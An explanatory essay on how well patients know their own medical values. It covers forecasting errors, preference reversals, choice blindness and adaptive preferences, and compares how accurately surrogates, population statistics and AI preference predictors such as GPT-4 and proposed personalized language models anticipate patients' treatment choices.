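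For the singer, this kind of error comes mostly from lacking a fact. Doctors can tell her how people usually feel a year after losing the larynx, as they would a survival rate. *Decision-making strategies* notes that prompting healthy people to think about how they might adapt narrows the gap between their estimates and patients' own. The doctor could also ask the singer whether she would still refuse surgery if she knew that she would be about as cheerful afterward as she is now. If she says yes, her *v* of 0.5 reflects what singing means to her, and no data on mood can correct it. If the question leads her to raise *v* to 0.8, surgery scores 0.48 against 0.40 for radiotherapy, so without that fact she would have chosen the wrong treatment.

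### Answers that depend on the question

People may not even have a settled preference to report. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered 261 male undergraduates pairs of bets. One bet in each pair gave a better chance of winning, and the other offered a bigger prize. The students first chose the bet they preferred and later put a price on each bet separately. They often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the other one.

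Suppose a student is offered two bets, a 90 percent chance of $10 and a 20 percent chance of $45, each worth $9 on average. He picks the first, but then says that it is worth $8 to him and that the second is worth $12. His prices contradict his choice about which bet he values more. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people think differently when they price bets than when they choose between them. Someone naming a price starts from the amount he could win and adjusts it, so the larger prize raises the price he names.

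Economists paid little attention to the result until Grether and Plott took it up in 1979, according to Loomes and Pogrebna's sketch of the history. Many psychologists, including Slovic, came to think that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than recalling one they already have. The way the question is asked then partly determines the answer. A doctor who measured the singer's *v* by offering her imaginary gambles might get a different number than one who asked how many years of life she would trade for her voice.

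*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino and found that patrons also used different strategies for choosing and for pricing. The students may have had little reason to think hard about a few dollars, but that doesn't seem to fully explain their answers. Small stakes also can't explain why the wording of survival figures affected physicians choosing between treatments for lung cancer, although those physicians were only imagining that they had the disease. Familiarity may matter more than the stakes. Someone who buys the same bread every week has had plenty of chances to find out what she likes, but almost nobody has practice weighing the loss of their voice against a risk of death, even though a decision that serious gives them every reason to think hard.

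Constructed preferences make the third premise empty rather than false. If the singer had no value of *v* before the doctor asked, there was nothing for her or anyone else to know. An expert might predict her answer to each form of the question without knowing which answer was really hers. The sensible course is to ask in several ways and see whether the answers agree. Some people's answers will. For example, a patient who has refused blood transfusions on religious grounds all her life will probably refuse them however the doctor phrases the question.

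### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also lose track of a choice within seconds. In the first experiment on choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive in each. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three trials, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87 percent of the swaps at the time and had still not detected 70 percent after the experiment ended. Some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

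According to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, later researchers found the same effect in consumer choices, moral decisions and symptom reports. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) cites experiments in which false feedback shifted people's political attitudes and later preferences. But that paper also presents evidence, from behavior and pupil measurements, that people detect swaps they don't report. Some of the 87 percent may therefore have noticed something odd but kept quiet or doubted themselves.

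Someone who fails to notice a swapped photograph may still have preferred one face, though the two may have been nearly equal in appeal. The made-up reasons matter more for medicine. A doctor who asks the singer why she prefers radiotherapy may hear an explanation that she made up on the spot and sincerely believes. If the doctor misremembers her choice and reads the wrong one back to her, her agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. She would be far more likely to notice a mistake that meant losing her larynx than a swapped photograph of a stranger, but a medical decision also includes many smaller choices that she might not remember making.

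### Preferences near the end of life

Studies of seriously ill patients test whether people know their own values when the stakes are high. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies that asked a total of 5,711 patients at least twice about matters such as resuscitation, where they wanted to die, and whether they valued longer life over comfort. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their answers.

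That figure overstates how unstable preferences are, because Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed any answer even once, and used the highest estimate where a study gave several. Under this definition, asking more often can raise the share of patients counted as unstable but never lower it. Among the 15 better studies, the share who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. Earlier reviews, which relied on studies with only two rounds a short time apart, had found preferences to be stable.

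Broad priorities may last longer than choices about particular treatments. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, researchers followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked how important six goals were to them. At least 80 percent gave stable ratings to each of five goals, including comfort, independence and supporting the people close to them, but only 61 percent did so for extending life. The study began with only 82 people. Murali and colleagues found no overall difference in stability between goals and specific preferences. Most research on older people has covered specific treatments, according to *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, so it is hard to say which pattern is typical.

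Whether a change in preference reveals a mistake depends on what caused it. Some studies in Murali's review linked changes to a poor understanding of the prognosis, and in one, patients who misunderstood their condition were more likely to move toward aggressive treatment. Those patients were probably moving away from what they would endorse on reflection. Others changed their minds while distressed or hopeless, which might be a passing mood or a realistic response to their situation. In another study, patients who had recently been in hospital were likely to switch to wanting to die at home. They had learned something about hospitals, so their new preference was better informed.

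All of this counts much more against relying on a form that a patient signed a year ago than against asking her now. Murali and colleagues similarly recommend that doctors prepare patients and families to make decisions when the time comes instead of depending on wishes recorded in advance.

### Wants shaped by limited options

A person may know exactly what she wants and still have reason to distrust that preference. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has adjusted it to what is available. The standard example is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A more troubling example is a woman in a strongly patriarchal community who sincerely prefers to go hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs.

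Enoch counts a preference as adaptive only if the person has come to rank an option lower because it is unavailable. Someone who takes her second choice because her first is impossible has not adapted her preferences, as long as she still ranks the first one higher. Someone who gives up a goal after learning that it requires more than she thought has not adapted hers either. By this test, the colostomy patients had adapted their moods but not their preferences, since they would still rather have been without the bag.

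Enoch sees something irrational in adaptive preferences, because they change for reasons unrelated to the merits of the options. The fox feels better for disliking the grapes, but that doesn't make them sour. Adapting can still be wise, since longing for the impossible makes people unhappy. Enoch also doesn't think this irrationality makes a preference any less a person's own.

Enoch thinks a preference counts for less when an injustice against the person shaped it. The hungry woman may endorse her preference completely and without inner conflict, but this may only show how deep the oppression goes. When she acts on it, she is living by a commitment she has only because others wronged her. She lacks what Enoch calls non-alienation, the part of autonomy that consists in one's life fitting one's own deep commitments. The injustice has to shape the preference in the right way, though. If a kidnapper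 locks a man in a room with a piano and he comes to love playing it, his love of the piano is still his own.

A preference loses more authority if the injustice behind it was grave and was its main cause, but a person can make the preference her own by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway. This loss of authority weakens one of the usual reasons not to interfere, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to interfere. The woman still has what Enoch calls sovereignty, the final say over her own life, and overriding her would violate it. If going hungry is the best of the bad options her community leaves her, her choice deserves full protection, because taking it away would leave her worse off.

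A patient whose doctors have dismissed her pain for years may tell a new doctor that she doesn't want pain relief. If she has given up asking because she expects another refusal, she has no adaptive preference, and the new doctor need only offer the drug. If she has come to believe that she would rather bear the pain even with relief freely available, her preference may be a product of how doctors treated her. In that case, the new doctor has good reason to raise the subject more than once and to tell her that the earlier doctors were wrong.

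Such cases are hard to tell apart. Enoch acknowledges that outsiders will often struggle to learn what caused a preference, and that people disagree about what is unjust. On a demanding theory of justice, few of anyone's preferences would be fully autonomous, which he calls a sad thought but not an implausible one. A doctor who has twenty minutes with a patient and a particular view of religion or family life could easily mistake an unfamiliar value for a damaged one. Adaptive preferences show that an accurate account of what a patient wants may not be enough, but they don't show that the doctor knows her values better.

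### Often wrong, but compared with whom?

Other people make mistakes about the patient's values too, often the same ones she makes. The people who underestimated life on dialysis were judging a condition from outside, as most doctors do. The Happier Lives Institute also describes a study in which donors to a charity for homeless people guessed how the recipients would rate their needs on a scale from 1 to 10. The donors guessed 8.84 for physical needs such as food and 6.81 for psychological needs such as purpose, but the recipients rated both at about 8.5.

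The patient's advantage depends on what "values" means. It is greatest when the word means what she would choose now, because a doctor can usually do no better than ask her, and smallest when it means how she would feel in a condition she has never experienced. The students who had never been through a breakup would have made better forecasts by asking the students who had than by imagining it themselves. Former patients can help the singer in the same way, although she can't learn from their average experience whether hers will be typical.

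Whether a patient knows better than others what she would endorse on reflection depends on the conditions. If she is frightened, misinformed or answering a leading question, someone who knows her well may predict her considered view better than she can state it at the time. But helping her reach that view would usually remove the other person's advantage, and a doctor can do much to help by correcting the facts and giving her time.

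A patient's deepest commitments are harder to judge. She has more evidence about them than anyone else, since she remembers what she gave up and what she regretted, but she also has motives to misread it. A husband or an old friend may see some of them more clearly than she does, though a doctor who met her last week probably won't.

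## What it would mean for an AI to know a person's values better than the person does

A husband or an old friend who understands the singer's commitments well has had years to watch her. A value model could have decades of her messages, purchases and medical records. If its developer claims that it knows her values better than she does, nobody can check the claim until the developer specifies what counts as her values, how accuracy is measured, and what the model is being compared with.

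The target is what the model predicts. It could be the singer's choice today, her later feelings, her considered view or her deepest commitments, and a model could predict one of these better than she does and another worse. The yardstick is the evidence used to judge whether a prediction was right. The rival is whatever the model has to outperform. "The singer" is too vague a rival, because she may answer badly when a stranger asks her in a corridor and much better after an hour with her doctor and her old diaries.

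A model knows someone's values better than she does if its predictions of a stated target match the yardstick more often than her own statements do after she has had a fair chance to inform herself and think.

Even that can mislead, because whom to defer to matters only when the person and the model disagree. Imagine 100 patients who each choose between two treatments. Their own statements match the yardstick in 80 cases, and the model's predictions match it in 85. Suppose both are right in 70 cases and both are wrong in 5. They disagree in the other 25, where the model is right 15 times and the patient 10 times. A doctor facing one of these disagreements should give the model a 60 percent chance of being right, even though it is right in 85 percent of all cases.

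### When the person's own answer is the yardstick

If the singer's statement today settles what she values today, she is right by definition and the model can at best match her. The developer's claim that the model knows her values better can be true only if something else determines who was right, such as the answer she gives later, the regret she reports, or what she endorses after reflection. Those also come from her, so the claim means that the model knows her values better than she did at the time, as judged by her at another time.

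When a patient has permanently lost the ability to decide, clinicians must ask what she would choose in this situation, a question that *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) discusses. Nobody can check a prediction about her, because she will never be able to answer. Researchers can only test the same method on people who still can. Since the patient is making no statement of her own, the alternative to the model's prediction is the judgment of a surrogate, usually a relative, who decides on her behalf.

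### How averaging can beat today's answer

Suppose a woman answers the same yes-or-no question many times, and each time she says yes with probability *q*, regardless of what she said before. Today's answer and tomorrow's are both yes with probability *q*² and both no with probability (1 − *q*)², so they match with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². A model that always predicts her more likely answer is right with probability *q* or 1 − *q*, whichever is larger.

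| Probability of her likelier answer | Today's answer matches tomorrow's | The model matches tomorrow's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

At *q* = 0.9, the model predicts the woman's answer tomorrow more accurately than she does, by 90 percent to 82, without any insight into her. She does worse because one in ten of her answers is a slip, and a slip is a poor predictor of what she will say tomorrow. The model doesn't need much data, either. If it went with the majority of three earlier answers, it would be right about 88 percent of the time, and so would she if she had written those answers down and consulted them.

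Psychologists found this effect long ago in experts. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when a mathematical model of a clinician's judgments will predict better than the clinician it came from. Such a model helps by removing the clinician's inconsistency, according to *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* gives the equation for a judge's accuracy, measured as the correlation between the judgments and the truth:

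accuracy = (*G* × *Rₑ* × *Rₛ*) + *C* × √(1 − *Rₛ*²) × √(1 − *Rₑ*²)

*G* measures how close the judge's rule is to the best rule, *Rₑ* measures how well the available cues predict the truth, and *Rₛ* measures how consistently the judge follows their own rule. *C* covers whatever the judge picks up that the rule leaves out. A model of the judge is perfectly consistent but misses everything in *C*, so its accuracy is *G* × *Rₑ*. If *G* is 0.75 and both *Rₑ* and *Rₛ* are 0.8, the model's accuracy is 0.60. The judge's accuracy is 0.48 if *C* is zero, but 0.62 if *C* is 0.4.

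People judging themselves may have a large *C*. The singer remembers how she felt after her last concert, and if she never told anyone, no model can learn it from her records. A clinician's diagnosis, unlike her judgment of herself, also has an outside standard, since it is right or wrong whatever the clinician later says.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), 1,052 American adults answered a long social survey twice, two weeks apart. The researchers compared both the second set of answers and the models' predictions with the first set, so a model could in principle match a person's first answers more often than the person did. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time, and none of the models did as well.

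How far a perfect model could have beaten them depends on why people changed their answers. If every question had been yes-or-no and equally stable, 79.5 percent agreement would put *q* at about 0.88, so a model that knew everyone's likelier answer would score 88 percent. If people instead never changed their answers to 59 percent of the questions and effectively answered the rest at random, agreement would still be 79.5 percent, but the perfect model would also score only 79.5 percent. Averaging helps only when people have a preference and sometimes misreport it.

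### What a later answer can miss

A model that predicts a person's future answers may not be predicting what she values. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 people to help researchers build "digital twins," AI simulations of particular individuals. They set aside some questions for testing the twins and later asked the same people those questions again. These included classic experiments on framing and sunk costs, and each person saw the same version both times. Someone swayed by a question's wording may well be swayed by it again two weeks later. A twin that predicted both answers would have captured how the wording affects her, which is useful to an advertiser but reveals little about what she wants.

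Averaging also assumes that *q* stays the same, but people change their minds. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The 404 who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer to a repeated case about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. Wavering was more common on cases people found harder and among people who weighed more features of the patients. Models trained on one person's choices made errors 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable.

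Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have been tired, in which case their earlier answers deserve more weight, or they might have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later ones do. Keswani and colleagues point out that the choices alone can't show which explanation is right. The participants were deciding which strangers should receive kidneys, over two weeks at most, so the figures may not apply to decisions about one's own treatment, but the same ambiguity would arise there because a record of choices doesn't include the reasons for them.

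Medical decisions add a further problem, because the patient gives the later answer after treatment. If the singer has surgery and says a year later that she values life without a voice at 0.9, she may have corrected a mistake, or the operation may have changed what she cares about. A model that predicted 0.9 would count as correct in either case.

### Regret and reflection as yardsticks

Regret is a judgment on the decision itself, but it is weak evidence that the decision was bad, because people can also regret a good decision that turned out badly. If the singer's *v* is 0.5, she is right to choose radiotherapy, but she may still wish she hadn't if the cancer returns. A lack of regret is also weak evidence that a decision was good, because people in the choice-blindness experiments readily defended choices they had never made.

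Regret surveys also leave out patients who died. On the singer's figures, 60 of every 100 patients who choose radiotherapy die, and the 40 survivors keep their voices. Hardly any of those survivors will report regret, even if many had a *v* of 0.9 and should have had surgery. A model that learned from those surveys would recommend radiotherapy far too often.

Endorsement after reflection comes closest to what the five-premise argument needs. A fair test might begin with the doctor recording her first answer and someone else sealing the model's prediction in an envelope. She would then get accurate survival figures, talk to people who have had each treatment, answer the question in several wordings and take a few days before giving her considered answer. The last step would be to check whether her first answer or the sealed prediction is closer to that considered answer.

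The envelope matters because a model can become more accurate by changing the person. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) takes this point from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin and illustrates it with a film service that keeps recommending a kind of film its customer only half likes. She watches the films because they are at the top of the list, and she grows fond of them, so the recommendations become correct. Similarly, if the singer's doctor tells her on the first day that the model predicts she will choose surgery, her later agreement may show only that she believed him.

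This test has problems too. Whoever arranges the reflection chooses which former patients she meets and decides when she has thought long enough, and some people will still be torn at the end. The test is also of limited use to the patients who take it, because by then they have their considered answers and no longer need a prediction. It is most informative about similar patients who have no time to reflect.

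### Does a prediction from other people's choices count?

Some critics would deny that a model knows a person's values even if it passed every test, because of how it reaches its predictions. They usually criticize preference predictors, tools that use population data or a patient's own records and words to estimate which treatment the patient would choose. A simple version might find that 90 percent of unmarried 34-year-old men with college degrees prefer one treatment, and predict that a patient in that group, which statisticians call a reference class, prefers it too.

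In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, Sharadin (2018) compares this to a well-known legal puzzle. A blue bus hits Jane's car. One company runs 99 percent of the blue buses in town, and a somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the other company. The statistic seems strong enough to win a civil case, yet most American courts would want evidence about this particular bus.

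His medical version is a thought experiment about a use of predictors that nobody advocates. A patient who can no longer speak for herself wrote in advance that she would not want extensive palliative care in exactly her present condition. The hospital gives it to her anyway, because 99.94 percent of people with her demographic characteristics want it. She seems to have a serious complaint, but it is hard to say what it is. Introspection is fallible, so if the percentage is high enough, following it is more likely to give her what she wants than following her document.

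The arithmetic supports him only if enough people make mistakes when they write down their wishes. Among 10,000 people like her, 9,994 want the care and 6 do not. If 1 percent of people write down the opposite of what they want, about 100 of those who want the care will refuse it in writing, along with the 6 who mean it. A hospital that overrode these refusals would be right about 94 percent of the time. If only one person in 10,000 made that mistake, it would be right about 14 percent of the time. Nobody has measured the actual error rate, and someone who deliberately writes down such an unusual wish has probably thought about it more than most.

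Sharadin offers two explanations of the complaint. One is that the hospital insults her autonomy by treating her preference as a product of her age, race and schooling, when she formed it for reasons. The other, which Sharadin leans toward, is that the hospital only appears to insult her. Suppose a guest brings wine because his host listens to public radio, whose listeners tend to prefer wine. He is using what he knows to bring her something she will enjoy, without assuming that the radio made her like it.

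Defenders of preference predictors similarly reply that a predictor can use a patient's birthplace as evidence of what she wants without treating it as the cause of her wish, let alone as a reason for or against a treatment. If a woman's husband could win a million dollars in a contest by guessing her medical preferences, she would want him to guess correctly, even if he didn't reason the way she does. They add that statistical evidence in court has to overcome a presumption in the defendant's favor, but there is no such default to overcome when a patient can't say what she wants and her doctors see no medically better option.

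This reply works for patients who have left no sign of their wishes. It also shows that a prediction can be accurate without following a person's own reasons. But once the patient can speak, the point about defaults counts against the predictor, because her own decision is then the default and the statistic must be strong enough to justify overriding it.

Villiger argues that adding personal data doesn't change the basic method. A model might use the number of baby videos a woman watches to predict that she would value being a parent. But that prediction depends on a generalization that people who watch more of these videos value parenthood more, so her data only place her in a narrower reference class. Some generalizations do come from one person's past, such as always choosing vanilla over strawberry, but they don't help with an experience unlike any that person has had. Villiger concludes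 that the model draws either on other people's values about parenthood or on the woman's own values about something else.

He seems right about the method, but the singer has never lived without a voice, so she too must rely on former patients' reports and on what she knows of herself in other situations. His argument shows that a model lacks direct access to how she would value that life, but not that she has such access or would predict more accurately.

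The choice of reference class causes a more practical difficulty. In *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions* (2019), Sharadin asks which facts a predictor should use and how much each should count, and warns that several reasonable models may give different answers. Suppose a patient is both a professional singer and the mother of school-age children. Most singers might refuse an operation that most such mothers would accept, so the prediction may depend on which group a model gives more weight. Testing can show which model predicts better across thousands of patients, but if two models do equally well, it can't show which is right about her.

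### Marchegiani's dilemma

Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) in 2024, partly to escape these objections. It would be a large language model with extra training on the patient's own emails, posts, browsing and purchases. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the model is unnecessary if the patient's records show what she wanted, because her family and doctors should look at those records instead. If the records don't show what she wanted, Marchegiani argues, the model is unhelpful because it fills the gap with patterns from everyone else's text.

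She also thinks it is worse than useless in both situations. Training removes who the patient was talking to, when, and whether she was joking. A model with no relevant information still produces a fluent answer, perhaps in the patient's own style, and a frightened family could easily mistake it for her wishes.

Her main example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralyzed for life if she survived. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralyzed people, and she often said she agreed. More recently she told a close friend that she was losing her faith and rethinking the matter, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. Marchegiani expects the model to reproduce the view that appears most often and predict that Alice would want life support. This averaging worked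 well when *q* was constant, but here it treats Alice's change of mind as noise.

Marchegiani instead proposes a "Patient Preference Retriever" that would search the patient's records for statements relevant to the decision and quote them with their date, source and context, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would weigh the statements. She accepts that this exposes more of the patient's private life, and other people's, than a prediction alone would. It may also leave the family undecided, which she regards as honest when the evidence is mixed.

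For Alice this is clearly better, since her relatives would see both the old statements and the doubts. But much evidence falls between the dilemma's two cases, in which records either reveal a preference to a careful reader or contain nothing useful. Park and colleagues found that their two-hour interviews contained explicit answers to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring answers to about four in ten. Thirty years of small decisions about tours and school plays could likewise reveal a commitment the singer never stated, which a search for relevant statements would miss.

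Retrieval still involves generalizing from other people. In Marchegiani's sample output, "My faith is a big part of who I am" appears among the statements suggesting that Alice wanted treatment. It belongs there only if religious people tend to want life support, which is the kind of inference the retriever was supposed to replace. Her family can at least see that inference and object to it. A patient who can still speak could read the statements herself and say which ones she still means.

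### A relapse and a denied commitment

A man who gave up drinking four months ago tells his doctor that he wants to stay sober. A model with access to his messages, purchases and sleep data estimates an 80 percent chance that he will drink within a month. Three weeks later he drinks, and the next morning he is miserable and pours away the rest of the alcohol.

If the target was his behavior, the model did better than he did, but if it was what he endorses on reflection, his own statement was right and the model had predicted nothing about it. Saying afterward that the relapse revealed what he "really" wanted changes the target. Averaging makes this easy to do. If he has quit and relapsed nine times, a model that averages his conduct will treat each resolution as a slip, while a model that averages what he says when sober will treat each relapse as one. Averaging works equally well on either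 record, so it can't determine which one contains his values.

His disowning the relapse doesn't settle what he values, since he may be telling his doctor what the doctor wants to hear. Telling a friend that he would rather drink a little and accept the risk would suggest that his resolution is weaker, while giving his bank card to his sister every payday would suggest that it is stronger. A model's conclusion from such evidence would be about his values, unlike the 80 percent forecast.

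The singer's case could go the other way. She says that music comes first, and she wants radiotherapy. But she has turned down tours for thirty years to stay near her children, and a model infers from this that she would give up her voice for a better chance of more years with them. She angrily denies it, but a year later she says it was true and that she had not wanted to see it.

This is the best candidate for a case in which a model knows someone's values better than she does, and some writers would give it practical weight. Villiger quotes the bioethicist Ben Schwan's suggestion that a personalized predictor might help justify overruling a competent patient whose decision conflicts with her more fundamental commitments. But her later agreement is good evidence only if the model's claim didn't produce it. One check is to show her two profiles, one drawn from her own records and one from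 those of another singer her age, without telling her which is which. If she recognizes herself in both, that recognition is weak evidence that the model is right about her.

The claims that people never come to accept also matter. If a model attributes hidden commitments to twenty people who deny them, and three later agree, people will tell the stories of those three and not mention the other seventeen. If the developer treats each denial as a sign that the commitment is deeply hidden, the claim becomes impossible to test.

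The singer has to choose a treatment this month, but if she changes her mind, it will be a year from now. For now, her doctor can consider her disagreement with the model and the model's record with earlier patients who said it was wrong. He can also show her the list of canceled tours and ask her about it.

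## How accurately relatives, statistics and AI predict a person's choices

No model yet has a long record of predicting the choices of patients like the singer. Most research on predicting medical choices concerns people who can no longer decide for themselves, and it compares each method with the surrogate who would otherwise decide for them. By law, surrogates are usually expected to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment.

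### Relatives

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarizes a 2006 review of 16 studies, which covered 151 imagined situations and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one situation, a stroke has left the patient in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake, and doctors must know whether to try to revive her if her heart stops. The patient answered for herself, and the surrogate separately guessed her answer. Overall, surrogates guessed correctly about 68 percent of the time.

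Surrogates picked by the patients predicted the patients' choices no more accurately than the next of kin the law would have appointed. Several studies found that doctors predicted less accurately than surrogates, which supports the premise that doctors know a patient's values less well than people close to her do.

Shalowitz and colleagues also report that talking about treatment beforehand didn't make surrogates more accurate, though some individual studies found that it did. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, describes one study of 60 pairs in which surrogates guessed more accurately after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. Accuracy in that review ranged from 33 to 100 percent, with a median of 71.

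It is hard to say how good 68 percent is, because when most patients want the same thing, someone who knows nothing about a particular patient can do much better than a coin toss. A policy of operating on everyone in the larynx study would have done so. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as "no more reliable than chance," which sounds wrong if chance means a coin toss, since that would be right only half the time.

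The table compares surrogates with that kind of guess. The stroke figures come from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, which questioned 200 pairs, and the last row comes from a Swiss survey of couples.

| Choice | Surrogates right | Right if everyone gets the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke: clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Stroke: clot-removal procedure or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
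| Stroke: standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Forgo life-prolonging measures if recovery is unlikely | 81.3% | 94.6% |

In every row, the surrogates would have been right more often if they had ignored what they knew about the patient and given the most common answer. They rarely recognized when a patient disagreed with the majority. For example, they identified two of the nineteen patients who wanted the clot-removal procedure.

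Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the clot-dissolving drug, 97.5 percent of patients and 97.5 percent of surrogates said yes, so answers paired at random would agree about 95.1 percent of the time. The observed agreement of 96 percent gives a kappa of only 0.18. That was the highest value in the stroke study, and the lowest was −0.02.

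In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) analyzed answers to the Swiss survey from 667 people aged 50 and over whose partners also took part. More than 80 percent thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well. On three treatment questions, those who said "very well" averaged about half a correct answer more than those who said they knew little. But even people who felt sure of their partner's wishes were often wrong, and 42 percent of them misjudged how much their partner cared about choosing where to die.

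### Predicting from what other people want

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule, based on surveys of the American public, in which the only information about the patient is her medical situation. It predicts that she wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance that she will end up able to reason, remember and communicate, and that she doesn't want it otherwise. On the scenarios with enough data to compare them, the rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases and surrogates in 78.4 percent. Both figures are well above 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier, with familiar situations such as comas and resuscitation.

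Although the rule and the relatives are equally accurate on average, they may make different mistakes. The rule is wrong about everyone who would want to be kept alive in a permanent coma. A daughter who knows that her father would want this can catch the rule's mistake, though the stroke study suggests that relatives don't do this often.

A better predictor would use more information about the patient. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a 2014 proposal by the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler to build one from large surveys. The surveys would record people's age, religion, education, health, attitudes and relevant experiences, along with their choices in imagined medical situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of people similar to an unconscious patient to estimate what she would choose.

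Researchers took eleven years to build a machine-learning version. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used data on 1,811 participants in the same Swiss survey to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in a medical record, and a third added information about what the person cared about. The researchers trained each model on four fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest, repeating this until everyone had been in a test group. Accuracy reached 70.6 percent, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

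Much of that accuracy comes from predicting what the majority prefers. In Meier and colleagues' part of the survey, 63.3 percent of people wanted resuscitation, so predicting "yes" for everyone would be right about 63 percent of the time. The best model was roughly seven percentage points more accurate.

The model's lead over partners may also depend on how the researchers counted partners who didn't know. The survey let people answer that they had no idea, while a model always produces a prediction. Meier and colleagues found that 27.3 percent of people were wrong about their partner's wish for resuscitation. In *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the medical podcast Code & Cure, the hosts recalled from the paper by Starke and colleagues that partners were right about 58 percent of the time. If both figures hold for the same people, about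 15 percent had no idea, and those who gave an answer were right about 68 percent of the time, nearly as often as the best model. This calculation is rough, because the 58 percent figure was recalled from memory and the samples differ slightly, but it suggests that a predictor would help most when a partner admits to not knowing.

The survey also asked people about resuscitation in their current health, which 85 percent of Meier's respondents rated as good or better. A healthy 60-year-old who wants doctors to restart his heart may not want that after months in intensive care. Accurate predictions of the first choice don't establish that a model can predict the second, which is the one surrogates usually have to make.

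### How a personalized predictor would work

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) first proposed the personalized predictor that Marchegiani criticizes. It would be a language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on material by or about one patient so that its output becomes more like what that person would write. Someone would then describe the medical situation and ask which treatment the patient would choose. Small changes in the wording of the request can change the answer, so developers might ask in many different ways and combine the results.

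Most experiments leave the model as it is and put the person's earlier answers into the prompt along with the new question, which takes less computing than fine-tuning. If this method fails, that doesn't prove fine-tuning would fail too.

The people who proposed the fine-tuned version have not finished a prototype. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), they suggest testing one on people who can still decide for themselves, by comparing its guesses and relatives' guesses with what those people say they want. They also suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. A predictor that used only older data would have to guess the preferences these people stated shortly before losing it. This would be a harder and more useful test, because serious illness can change what people want.

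Earp and colleagues are optimistic partly because a language model reached about 85 percent accuracy in an interview study. That figure appears to be relative to people's own consistency. Park and colleagues found that people repeat 79.5 percent of their answers after two weeks, so a model that does 85 percent as well would match about 68 percent of their answers. That is close to the usual accuracy of surrogates, but they were answering much harder questions than those in a general social survey.

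Patients could check the predictions themselves. Earp and colleagues describe a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a predictor draft a person's advance directive, which she then corrects while she still can. If she read the draft critically, her corrections would show where the predictor was wrong.

### GPT-4 and patients made of numbers

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, could learn a patient's preferences from a few of her choices. They generated 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of surviving long-term, limits on health, and cost. GPT-4 received 28 of each patient's choices and predicted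 the other 20.

GPT-4 was right 70.5 percent of the time when every patient's sample contained the same questions, and 69.9 percent when the questions were random. With only five sample choices, its accuracy was 53 percent, barely better than a coin toss. Accuracy rose to 64 percent with ten choices and then leveled off. It was also higher when the two treatments differed more obviously, but doctors would need the least help in those cases.

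The patients in that study had similar preferences. In a follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same team again had GPT-4 predict choices, this time for 605 synthetic patients whose preferences varied. Each patient chose from pairs of donor kidneys that differed in how long the patient would wait and how long the kidney would work well or poorly. GPT-4 predicted an unseen choice correctly 75.5 percent of the time after seeing one of the patient's earlier choices, 78.2 percent after three, and 80.0 percent after five.

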